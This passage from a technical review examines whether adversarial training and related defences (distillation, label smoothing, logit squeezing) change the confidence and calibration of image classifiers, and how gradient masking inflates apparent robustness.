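Every method also uses label smoothing of 0.4, which by the usual formula gives the right class a training target of 64% when there are ten classes. Pan and Yao consider this neutral because it applies to all methods equally, but some may benefit from it more than others. The smoothing also pulls every network towards moderate confidence, so we can't tell from the benchmark which single-step methods would otherwise make confident errors.

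### The leading networks and the dispute over generated pictures

On small networks without extra data, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely improved in years. *Robust Alignment* lists 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for a method from 2020, about the same as the best results in the FastAT Benchmark.

The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scores far higher, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% robust accuracy for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues and calls it state of the art, although the network had fallen to fifth place. For comparison, the leaderboard entry for the random-start FGSM training of Wong and colleagues has 43.21% robust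 accuracy.

The leader's clean accuracy is 1.1 points below that of the undefended network on the same leaderboard. This gap probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the two networks differ in size and training data, and a large ordinary network trained with the same extra pictures would probably do better. Bunzel also warns about comparing robust networks with ordinary ones of different designs. Even the leader has a boundary error of at least 20%, since AutoAttack defeats it on that many pictures that it otherwise classifies correctly.

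Leading networks increasingly train on images from generative models, in some cases hundreds of millions of them. This is the obvious remedy if limited data causes much of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Pan and Yao object that so many generated images blur the boundary between training and test data, which may inflate robustness scores. They rely on a 2025 paper that both co-wrote, and their benchmark bans generated data.

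The objection is weaker when the generator was trained only on the training pictures. Its output then can't contain information about particular test pictures, so a resemblance to the test set isn't cheating in itself. If the generator was trained on outside pictures, the classifier indirectly has more real data than its competitors, and its score is weaker evidence about the training method. New test pictures would help to show whether resemblance to the old test set inflates the scores. If it does, networks trained on generated pictures should lose more robust accuracy on the new test pictures than networks trained without generated pictures.

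## Whether adversarial training makes wrong answers less confident

A network that gives up some clean accuracy for robustness may gain something else in return, if its mistakes become easier to recognise. Such an improvement can take three forms, and a defence can achieve one without the others:

- The network makes fewer confident errors, if only because it makes fewer errors.
- The errors that remain are less confident.
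- Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, so a threshold catches more of the mistakes.

Confidence on errors measures only how confident the model is in the answers it still gets wrong, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Counting confident errors also requires the error rate.

### What the 81.4% figure means

The 2014 experiment on MNIST is a natural place to start, because both the training and the test used a single step.

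| | Ordinary training | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under FGSM | 89.4% | 17.9% |
| Confidence on errors | 97.6% | 81.4% |
| Error rate × confidence on errors | 0.873 | 0.146 |
| Errors with at least 90% confidence, as a share of all attacked digits | at least 68% | at most 17.9% |

The product in the third row is the average confidence in wrong answers over all attacked digits, counting each right answer as zero. It fell by more than 80%, almost entirely because the network made fewer errors. If the error rate had fallen but confidence on errors had stayed the same, the product would still have dropped to 0.175. The last row is calculated from the averages alone. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so an average of 97.6% means that the ordinary network made at least 76% of its errors with 90% confidence or more.

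FGSM training therefore greatly reduced the number of confident errors. The fall in average confidence on errors, from 97.6% to 81.4%, is harder to interpret because the averages cover different digits: about 8,940 of the 10,000 test digits for the ordinary network and about 1,790 for the defended one. If a network makes four errors with confidences of 60%, 60%, 95% and 95%, the average is 77.5%. A defence could raise that average to 95% by correcting the two 60% errors, or lower it to 60% by correcting the two 95% errors, without changing the confidence of any remaining error.

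This kind of selection can't explain the whole fall, provided the ordinary network also misclassified the 1,790 digits that defeated the defended one. The ordinary network's errors fell short of full confidence by 2.4 points on average. Even if all of that shortfall belonged to those 1,790 digits, its average confidence on them would still have been 88.0%. At least 6.6 of the 16.2 points must then reflect lower confidence on the same digits. The true reduction could also be slightly larger than 16.2 points, if the digits that still cause errors are those on which the ordinary network was most confident. (The attacked pictures are not identical in any case, since FGSM computes a different perturbation for each network.)

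An average confidence of 81.4% is still high for a system that relies on confidence to catch mistakes. At least 63% of the remaining errors must have had more than 50% confidence, so a threshold at 50% would have missed most of them. The 2014 paper doesn't give the confidence of the right answers, so the AUROC is unknown. Its figures cover only FGSM. If the training masked the network's gradients, PGD would find further errors, and these could be more confident.

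### Smoother predictions in deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used FGSM training to get better probabilities. They trained several networks from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. Each network minimised the sum of its losses on clean and FGSM-perturbed inputs, with ε set to 1% of the input range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255.

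They reasoned that a network's predictions should change little near a training picture. Smoothing the predictions in every direction would be far too slow, because there are 2ⁿ ways to raise or lower the n pixel values in a picture. FGSM picks a combination of changes that is likely to raise the loss, so training on it should smooth the predictions more than training on a random one.

One of their measures was the Brier score, for which lower is better:

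(1/K) Σₖ (tₖ − pₖ)²

Here tₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, a wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60% confidence, while a right answer at 95% scores 0.0025.

On MNIST, FGSM training improved accuracy, the Brier score and the cross-entropy for ensembles of every size, and it worked better than training on inputs perturbed in random directions. On SVHN, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles on ImageNet, but without FGSM training, to save computation.

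Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also gave the MNIST networks pictures of letters, so that every answer was wrong. The entropy of the outputs rose as they added networks to the ensemble, slightly faster with FGSM training. This is modest evidence that single-step training makes wrong answers less certain, but only on unfamiliar pictures, and the main experiments include no attacked pictures. The Brier score can't isolate the effect on confidence, because it improves both when accuracy rises and when confidence becomes more appropriate. They were motivated to use the method by smoothing, but did not measure smoothing separately.

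### Calibration on corrupted pictures

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured calibration on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG artefacts, each at five strengths. They trained on single-step attacks with small budgets, where catastrophic overfitting is not a problem. The best maximum-norm budget on CIFAR-10 was 1/255. The last column below adds accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) to give the highest possible average confidence, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE.

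| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, single L2 step | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet-100, FGSM | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% | 60.1% |
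| ImageNet-100, single L2 step | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% | 57.8% |

A network's average confidence reaches its upper limit, accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), if the network is overconfident in every bin, which is common on corrupted images. If that was true of these networks, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 slightly raised average confidence, and the ECE fell because accuracy rose by eight points. In that case, the lower ECE does not show whether wrong answers became less confident. On ImageNet-100, FGSM training made the ECE worse, although Kireev and colleagues describe adversarial training as improving calibration on both datasets.

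With larger budgets, the ECE on CIFAR-10 kept falling, but accuracy on damaged pictures fell too. At 8/255, where Kireev and colleagues switched to PGD-10 for training, accuracy was 73.8%, about the same as after ordinary training. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the lower ECE at that budget, so the network was probably less confident. They point out that ECE is expected to fall as the budget grows, because a network that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated.

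Temperature scaling improved calibration nearly as much as FGSM training did. It lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's ECE on damaged pictures from 16.6% to 11.3%, compared with 10.8% for FGSM training, but it can't raise accuracy. Combining the two methods reduced the ECE to 6.7%.

### Seventy-one robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

Most of the evidence on attacked images comes from networks trained against multi-step attacks. Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same architectures. They tested both on clean images and on images attacked with PGD or Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The collection includes a few single-step networks, such as the random-start network of Wong and colleagues, but the averages combine them with the rest.

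On clean CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks were generally less confident in both their right and wrong answers. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks were more confident when right. Under Square Attack, the robust networks' average confidence hardly changed, while that of the ordinary networks varied widely. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

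Two designs didn't fit the pattern. One normalises the features and the last layer's weights, and the other combines three pre-trained networks. Both had unusually low confidence in all their answers, with or without adversarial training. A network's design alone can therefore make its errors less confident without making them easier to tell from its right answers.

The table gives the AUROC for six of the CIFAR-10 networks. The first three share an 18-layer design, and the last three share a wider 28-layer one.

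| Network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 18 layers, multi-step training | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 18 layers, FGSM training and modified pooling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 28 layers, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 28 layers, multi-step training | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 28 layers, multi-step training and learned activations | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

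On clean pictures, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in the ordinary networks. Under PGD the difference was enormous. In the ordinary 18-layer network, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only about 9% of pairs, so a threshold would mostly have accepted the wrong answers. (PGD leaves such a network with few right answers, so this AUROC rests on a small number of them.)

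The Square Attack scores probably make all the networks look better than they are. The attack stops as soon as the network's answer changes, so the misclassified inputs it produces tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

Grabinski and colleagues also found that, on corrupted images, the robust networks were generally less overconfident and their confidence usually separated right answers from wrong ones better. The exceptions were changes in colour and light, such as fog, brightness, contrast and saturation. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks overfit to the kind of attack they trained on, because their advantage in detecting attacks was large for PGD and small for Square Attack.

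The pairs differ in more than adversarial training. Many of the robust networks were trained on extra or generated images, while the ordinary ones all used a single recipe without outside data. One of the largest designs reached 87.9% clean accuracy with the ordinary recipe, while one of its robust versions reached 91.1%. The study is good evidence that published robust networks are less confident when they are wrong, but weaker evidence that training on attacks is the cause, because it compares whole training recipes.

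### An impossible calibration error

Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE for the CIFAR-10 networks on clean pictures: 67% for the ordinary networks and 19% for the robust ones. The figure for the ordinary networks can't be a normal ECE if they are overconfident, as the same study finds. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, then

ECE = average confidence − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

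According to the study's appendix, most of the ordinary networks have a clean accuracy of about 95%, so overconfidence could give them an ECE of at most about 5%. For the least accurate network, at 76.3%, the limit is about 24%. A network with 95% accuracy could have an ECE of 67% only if its average confidence were about 28%, and the confidence plots don't show an average that low.

The CIFAR-100 ECE figures fail the same check. The ordinary networks have a mean ECE of 31% but an average error rate of only about 27%. The reported figures may be another quantity, perhaps the average confidence on errors, but that is a guess. They can't be used as evidence that adversarial training improves calibration. The separate averages for right and wrong answers don't depend on these ECE figures.

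### ImageNet and a conflicting result

On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues compared five robust networks with an ordinary ResNet-50, using attacks with ε = 4/255. The ordinary network had the highest confidence in its wrong answers. One of the five robust networks was a ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues had trained with single-step attacks, so the finding holds for at least one case of single-step training. That network had 53.8% clean accuracy and 29.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 63.9% and 42.2% for a ResNet-50 trained on multi-step attacks.

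Grabinski and colleagues used precision-recall curves to test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on ImageNet. The largest network did best under attack and the smallest did worst. But accuracy also raises these curves. If a system accepts every answer, its precision equals its accuracy, so the largest network would have an advantage even if its confidence carried no information.

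A broader study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), found no improvement in calibration. It compared 11 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary versions on clean pictures. Calibration error was slightly higher after adversarial training (0.0068 compared with 0.0056), but this is weak evidence of a difference, since the p-value was between 0.1 and 0.2. Across all 326 networks in the study, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated.

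The score is the geometric mean of the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) and a class-wise error, which averages the calibration gaps over all 1,000 classes. The class-wise error is tiny because most classes get almost no probability for any given picture. For example, an ECE of 5% and a class-wise error of 0.06% combine to about 0.0055 (0.55%).

When Hesse and colleagues restricted the comparison to the three ImageNet designs that Grabinski and colleagues had used, adversarial training appeared to help, with an average ECE of 8.8% compared with 27.2% without it. They conclude that the earlier result depended on the choice of networks. The 27.2% may also reflect underconfidence in some of the ordinary networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet pictures wrong, so overconfidence could produce an ECE that large only if the networks were almost certain of every answer.

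The two studies do not contradict each other about confidence in wrong answers. Hesse and colleagues combine overconfidence and underconfidence into one score, measured without an attack. Grabinski and colleagues say that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean images, but are consistently less overconfident. If adversarial training also lowers confidence in right answers, calibration can get worse while wrong answers become less confident.

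### Which pictures cause the errors

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link between robustness and calibration within a single network. They measured how far, in L2 norm, a Carlini–Wagner attack had to move each clean test picture before the network's answer changed. They then sorted the pictures by this distance into ten equal groups and calculated the ECE of each group.

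Ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were less accurate and less confident on pictures that were easy to attack. But accuracy fell further than confidence, so the networks were most overconfident on these pictures. On the pictures that were hardest to attack, the expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the network was fairly well calibrated even on the pictures that were easiest to attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

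The answers from five separately trained networks also differed more for easily attacked pictures. This may help explain why averaging several networks improves confidence estimates, since an average of conflicting answers can't be confident.

The link between vulnerability to attack and poor calibration comes from comparing pictures within an ordinary network, so it doesn't show that adversarial training improves calibration. Both may reflect something else, such as how unusual a picture is. Qin and colleagues used the link to design a different remedy, which softens training labels by amounts that depend on how easy the pictures are to attack. If the network's confidence exceeds its accuracy on a group of validation pictures, the method lowers the target probability for training pictures that are equally easy to attack. This improved calibration, particularly on data that differed from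 the training data, without training on attacked pictures.

If the pictures that are easiest to attack also get the most overconfident predictions, the errors that remain after a defence are not a random sample of the earlier ones, which matters when comparing confidence on errors. This is less of a problem when comparing two robust networks. Pan ranked 500 CIFAR-10 pictures by how well they survived AutoAttack in 16 networks that had not collapsed. The rankings were very similar, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. For a collapsed network, the correlation was 0.39.

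### Why confidence might fall

None of these studies isolates why robust networks are less confident when they are wrong. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

**Smaller logit margins.** An ordinary network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, so it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. A network in adversarial training usually still gets some of the attacked training pictures wrong, and larger logits raise the loss on those. Suppose there are two classes, and the right class leads by 1 on a share r of the attacked pictures and trails by 1 on the rest. If training multiplies all the logits by s, the average loss is

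r · log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + (1 − r) · log(1 + eˢ)

The loss is lowest when 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) = r, where s is the scale of the logits and r is the fraction of training examples the model classifies correctly. With r = 0.9, the best scale is about 2.2, which gives every answer 90% confidence. With r = 1, the loss keeps falling as s grows. An attack that succeeds on part of the training set therefore limits the size of the logits.

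If this explanation is right, confidence should fall as the budget grows, which fits the trend that Kireev and colleagues saw. It should fall too little if the network memorises the attacked training pictures. In the PGD-trained network of Yang and colleagues, for example, confidence that matched its 93% accuracy on attacked training pictures would be far too high for its 43.5% accuracy on attacked test pictures. Smaller margins remain a hypothesis without a direct test, which would compare the margins of robust and ordinary networks trained in otherwise identical ways.

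**Smoother outputs.** If the outputs change less in response to an attack, the full step doesn't carry a picture as far past the boundary. The earlier logistic regression shows how this differs from simply scaling down the logits:

| Change to the model | Clean logit | Effect of the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −3.92 | wrong, 87% |
| Weights and bias halved | 1 | −1.96 | wrong, 72% |
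| Attack has less effect | 2 | −2.50 | wrong, 62% |
| Attack has much less effect | 2 | −1.50 | right, 62% |

Halving a network's weights and bias makes it less confident in an error but can't correct the error. Smoothing its outputs first lowers its confidence in the error and then removes the error. This would explain why robust networks tend to make fewer errors and to be less confident in the ones they make.

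Some training recipes use label smoothing, which reduces confidence directly. With K classes and smoothing strength s, the usual target for the right class is 1 − s + s/K, and each wrong class gets s/K. In the FastAT Benchmark's recipe, which Pan also follows, these targets are 64% and 4% for ten classes. A network that matched them exactly would have a logit margin of log(0.64 / 0.04) = 2.77, with or without an attack.

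Shortly before a collapse, Pan measured median logit margins of 1.02 and 1.62. A margin of m limits confidence to at most 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), so these medians correspond to at most 73% and 83%. These limits are low for clean pictures, but it is difficult to tell how much adversarial training contributed, because label smoothing would have reduced confidence even without the attacked pictures. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with an ordinary network trained with the same smoothing.

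Image networks shrink their internal maps of the picture in a step called pooling or downsampling. If this step simply skips values, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an effect known as aliasing. Frequency low cut pooling removes the fine patterns first. Grabinski and colleagues trained ten 18-layer networks with this pooling, using random-start FGSM with ε = 8/255. Under attack, the networks were highly confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. In a comparison of several pooling methods, all with adversarial training, this one had the highest AUROC under both attacks. This is some of the most direct evidence on confidence after single-step training, though it applies to an unusual network design.

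The activation function may matter too. Rectified linear units, which nearly all the networks in the study use, tend to produce high confidence far from the training data. The one robust network with learned activation functions had an AUROC of 0.98 under PGD, compared with 0.96 for a robust network of the same size with ordinary ones. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single network and the two networks also differ in their training. On damaged pictures, neither the pooling nor the activation function made much difference.

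### Too little confidence in right answers

Lower confidence can cause problems when the answer is right. If a driver-assistance system recognises a road sign correctly but with low confidence, it may react late or hand over control unnecessarily. The robust networks in the 71 pairs were less confident in their right answers as well as their wrong ones, so they may be underconfident.

A network can be underconfident on clean pictures and overconfident under attack. In Pan's four final CIFAR-10 runs, clean accuracy was about 80% and AutoAttack accuracy about 50%. Pan did not report confidence, but suppose it averaged 64%, the label-smoothing target for the right class, in both cases. The network would then be underconfident by 16 points on clean pictures and overconfident by 14 points under attack. Raising the temperature would reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence, and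 lowering it would do the reverse.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, look for underconfidence directly. Their attack changes a picture so that the network keeps its right answer but becomes unsure of it. It minimises, in several steps,

loss for the true class + λ · loss for equal probabilities

The loss for the true class keeps the answer correct, and the other loss flattens the probabilities. The combined loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and the chosen λ of 5, this is 25%, and each of the other classes gets about 8%. In one ImageNet example, a ResNet-50 classified a dog correctly as a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. After an ordinary attack, it classified the dog as an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. After the inverse attack,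 it still classified the dog as a Samoyed, but with only 2.3% confidence.

On CIFAR-10, the inverse attack made an ordinary network underconfident, while random noise and PGD made it overconfident. PGD's effect was larger, partly because an attack that lowers confidence can easily change the answer by accident. Cheng and colleagues propose adding both kinds of attacked picture to the training data to make a network robust and well calibrated. The evidence is thin so far, because they have published only a draft in which the tables for the main comparison are empty. Their experiments also use only multi-step attacks.

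### Confidence before and after a collapse

Literature searches found no study that measured ECE, AUROC or confidence on errors just before and just after catastrophic overfitting. This is a serious gap for single-step training, because a defence that makes errors less confident might lose that benefit when it loses its robustness.

*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) comes closest to measuring confidence in wrong answers, by comparing a network's logits on FGSM and PGD examples during training. Under FGSM training, the logits barely differed at first, but the gap grew rapidly once catastrophic overfitting began. Under PGD-7 training, the gap remained stable. The gap reflects how differently the network responds to the two attacks, but not how confident its wrong answers are.

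One reason to expect confidence to rise after a collapse is that single-step training is then close to ordinary training, so the network can lower the loss further by enlarging its logits. Pan's proposed mechanism for the collapse also involves growing logit margins. Two of Pan's runs that collapsed without protection ended with clean accuracies above 92% and AutoAttack accuracies of about 7.5%, so their accuracy had become much like that of ordinary networks. If their confidence changed in the same way, the collapse also restored high confidence in their wrong answers.

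Pan's frequent checkpoints would make this fairly easy to test. The measurement should compare the same test pictures before and after the collapse, using a strong attack as well as FGSM. It would also need a second set of runs without label smoothing, because label smoothing could hide much of the rise in confidence.

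## Defences that make outputs softer or sharper

Adversarial training changes a network's confidence indirectly, as the network learns to resist attacks. Some defences that need less computation change the scale of the outputs directly. Defensive distillation makes them sharper, while label smoothing and penalties on large logits make them softer. All three have produced high accuracy under FGSM, but better attacks removed much of it.

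### Confidence as side effect or cause

A simple estimate shows how confidence and robustness can come apart. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treat the logits as linear near a picture and work out the smallest FGSM step that changes the answer from the true class t to a wrong class i:

ε ≈ (zₜ − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓzₜ − ∇ₓzᵢ‖₁

The numerator is the logit margin, and the denominator is the rate at which an attack can reduce it. In the earlier logistic regression, the margin is 2 and the rate is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so the step is 0.051. Multiplying the logit by ten multiplies both numbers by ten, so the step stays at 0.051, but the confidence rises from 88% to 99.9999998%.

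Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST, using a multi-step attack, shrinks both the margin and the rate. The rate shrinks much more, so the network becomes more robust and also less confident. Here the lower confidence is a side effect of real robustness. (This also supports the idea that smaller margins help to explain why robust networks are less confident.)

A defence that only rescales the logits does not change how large a perturbation is needed to cause a misclassification. If accuracy under attack still rises, the attack must be failing to find perturbations that would work, and the change in confidence causes the apparent robustness.

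### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by using the same design for both networks. Both train with a temperature T in the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
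2. Run it on the training pictures and record its output probabilities.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities hold more information than ordinary labels. A badly written 7, for example, might be recorded as 60% likely to be a 7 and 40% likely to be a 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped that such labels would stop the network from fitting its training pictures too closely and make its outputs change more gradually near those pictures.

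Their main test used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at T = 100.

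Distillation also made the network more confident. Papernot and colleagues averaged its confidence over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting each wrong answer as zero, and got 71.85% at T = 1 and 81.06% at T = 20. Accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, so the correct answers must have averaged about 99.6% confidence. They gave no figure for the wrong answers, but the same scaling applies to them.

### How extreme confidence stops a gradient attack

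With two classes and a logit margin of m, the earlier formula for the input gradient becomes

∇ₓ loss = (1 − pₜ) · (∇ₓz_wrong − ∇ₓzₜ), where 1 − pₜ = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

| Margin m | 1 − pₜ | 1 − pₜ after dividing the logits by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.12 |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Since FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, a small gradient stops the attack only if it rounds to zero. Near 1, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so at a margin of 40 the computer stores pₜ as exactly 1, and 1 − pₜ becomes zero. The wrong class's probability may still be stored as a tiny positive number, but the smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at a margin of 500 it rounds to zero too. The sign of a zero gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the picture unchanged and the model's measured "robust accuracy" equals its clean accuracy.

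Dividing the logits by a temperature restores the gradient without changing the model's predictions. With a temperature of 20, a margin of 40 becomes 2, and the factor that scales the gradient rises to 0.12.

Distilled networks have very large logits. During training at temperature T = 100, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Setting T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the total size of the logits averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. Papernot and colleagues had found that a distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 8 for an ordinary network, and took this as a sign that the distilled network was smoother.

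Carlini and Wagner changed the original attack to use softmax probabilities computed from the logits divided by T, and made two smaller adjustments. Against a distilled network, the modified attack caused 96.4% of MNIST digits to be classified as a chosen wrong class, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% of digits and changed 45 pixels on average, so distillation had not made the digits harder to attack.

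Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports that distillation still resisted FGSM after they divided the logits by T, which they could not explain. Rounding therefore can't be the only reason FGSM fails. But the distilled MNIST network was still vulnerable to changes well below the 0.3 per pixel that Papernot and McDaniel allowed FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's own maximum-norm attack always reached a randomly chosen wrong class, with an average maximum change of 0.18 per pixel, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary network. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that TGSM, a much simpler method than theirs, also gets past distillation.

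### Label smoothing

Label smoothing of strength s spreads a share s of each training label evenly over all K classes. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show that this adds a penalty on the logit margins to the ordinary cross-entropy:

smoothed loss = −log pₜ + (s/K) · Σᵢ (zₜ − zᵢ)

The first term rewards larger margins and the second punishes them. If all the margins are equal, the two balance at

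m = log( 1 + K(1 − s)/s )

For ten classes, this gives:

| Smoothing strength s | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 19% |

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) uses a slightly different version that assigns all of s to the wrong classes. It also proposes variants that distribute s unevenly, such as adversarial label smoothing, which gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit. The table shows the paper's results for a small network on SVHN, the house-number dataset, with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255).

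| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Repeated FGSM steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 19.5% | 11.7% |
| Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | 89.4% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial label smoothing, s = 0.4 | 87.9% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| PGD with three steps | 83.1% | 47.5% | 41.9% |

On these figures, label smoothing matches adversarial training without extra computation and with higher clean accuracy. However, the results at ε = 0.2 are a warning sign. The network with adversarial label smoothing had 38.1% accuracy under one step and 43.5% under repeated steps, although repeated steps should do more damage. Goibert and Dohmatob also say in a footnote that more iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack would have broken their SVHN network and one of their CIFAR-10 networks.

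Fu and colleagues put the defence through much harder tests. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with s = 0.9 and compared it with a PGD-trained network at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD-20 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD-20 on the logit margin | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD on the cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
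| PGD with 20 varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The network with label smoothing looks far more robust than the PGD-trained one until it faces stronger attacks. It is clearly masking gradients, because a transferred attack, which does not use its gradients, does far more damage than ordinary PGD with full access to the network.

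Label smoothing masks gradients differently from distillation. At s = 0.9 the outputs are nearly flat, so the softmax has not saturated. PGD on the logit margin also failed, even though it bypasses the softmax. Fu and colleagues conclude that gradients near the original picture lead the attack to a poor local solution, but they don't know why label smoothing has this effect. Starting far from the picture helps the attack. A Carlini–Wagner attack left 37.83% accuracy when it started at the picture and 8.49% when it started from a black image.

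The defence also makes the network badly underconfident. If its confidence is close to the 19% target and its accuracy is about 95%, its expected calibration error (ECE) on clean pictures is roughly 76%.

Sharper outputs can hinder FGSM too. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) tested FGSM at 8/255 on networks trained with positive and negative smoothing. Negative smoothing sets the target for the right class above 100%, which pushes the network towards greater confidence. Positive smoothing lowered FGSM's success rate on almost all the networks, and negative smoothing could lower it even more. If raising and lowering confidence both seem to help, lower confidence can't be what makes a network robust.

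### Penalties on large logits

Logit squeezing penalises large logits directly. For a batch of pictures whose logits form a table Z, training minimises

loss + β · ‖Z‖

where ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced the penalty alongside logit pairing, which pushes the logits of two pictures towards each other. In adversarial logit pairing, the two are a clean picture and its attacked version. Kannan and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

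Squeezing alone does little for robustness. Shafahi and colleagues trained an MNIST network with squeezing (β = 2) and tested it with PGD-40. Its accuracy was 64.14% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the training images raised these figures to 97.17% and 76.08%. Label smoothing alone made their MNIST network slightly less robust, because the margin shrank as much as the gradients did. On CIFAR-10, noise combined with squeezing or smoothing reached about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

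Shafahi and colleagues report logit margins rather than confidence, and the margins did not always fall. Logit squeezing combined with noise increased them, even though squeezing shrinks the logits overall.

Some of this robustness may be real, since noise and squeezing together also shrank the gradients relative to the margin. But less noise worked better against FGSM, while iterative attacks and attacks with a random start required more. This suggests the network is flat only very close to the training pictures. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) tested squeezing and logit pairing on clean pictures, and found that both distort the loss surface and hinder gradient attacks "without providing actual robustness". It recommends trying many PGD settings and random restarts. Adversarial logit pairing, which does train on attacked pictures, was not drastically better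 than adversarial training alone.

### Rescaled text classifiers

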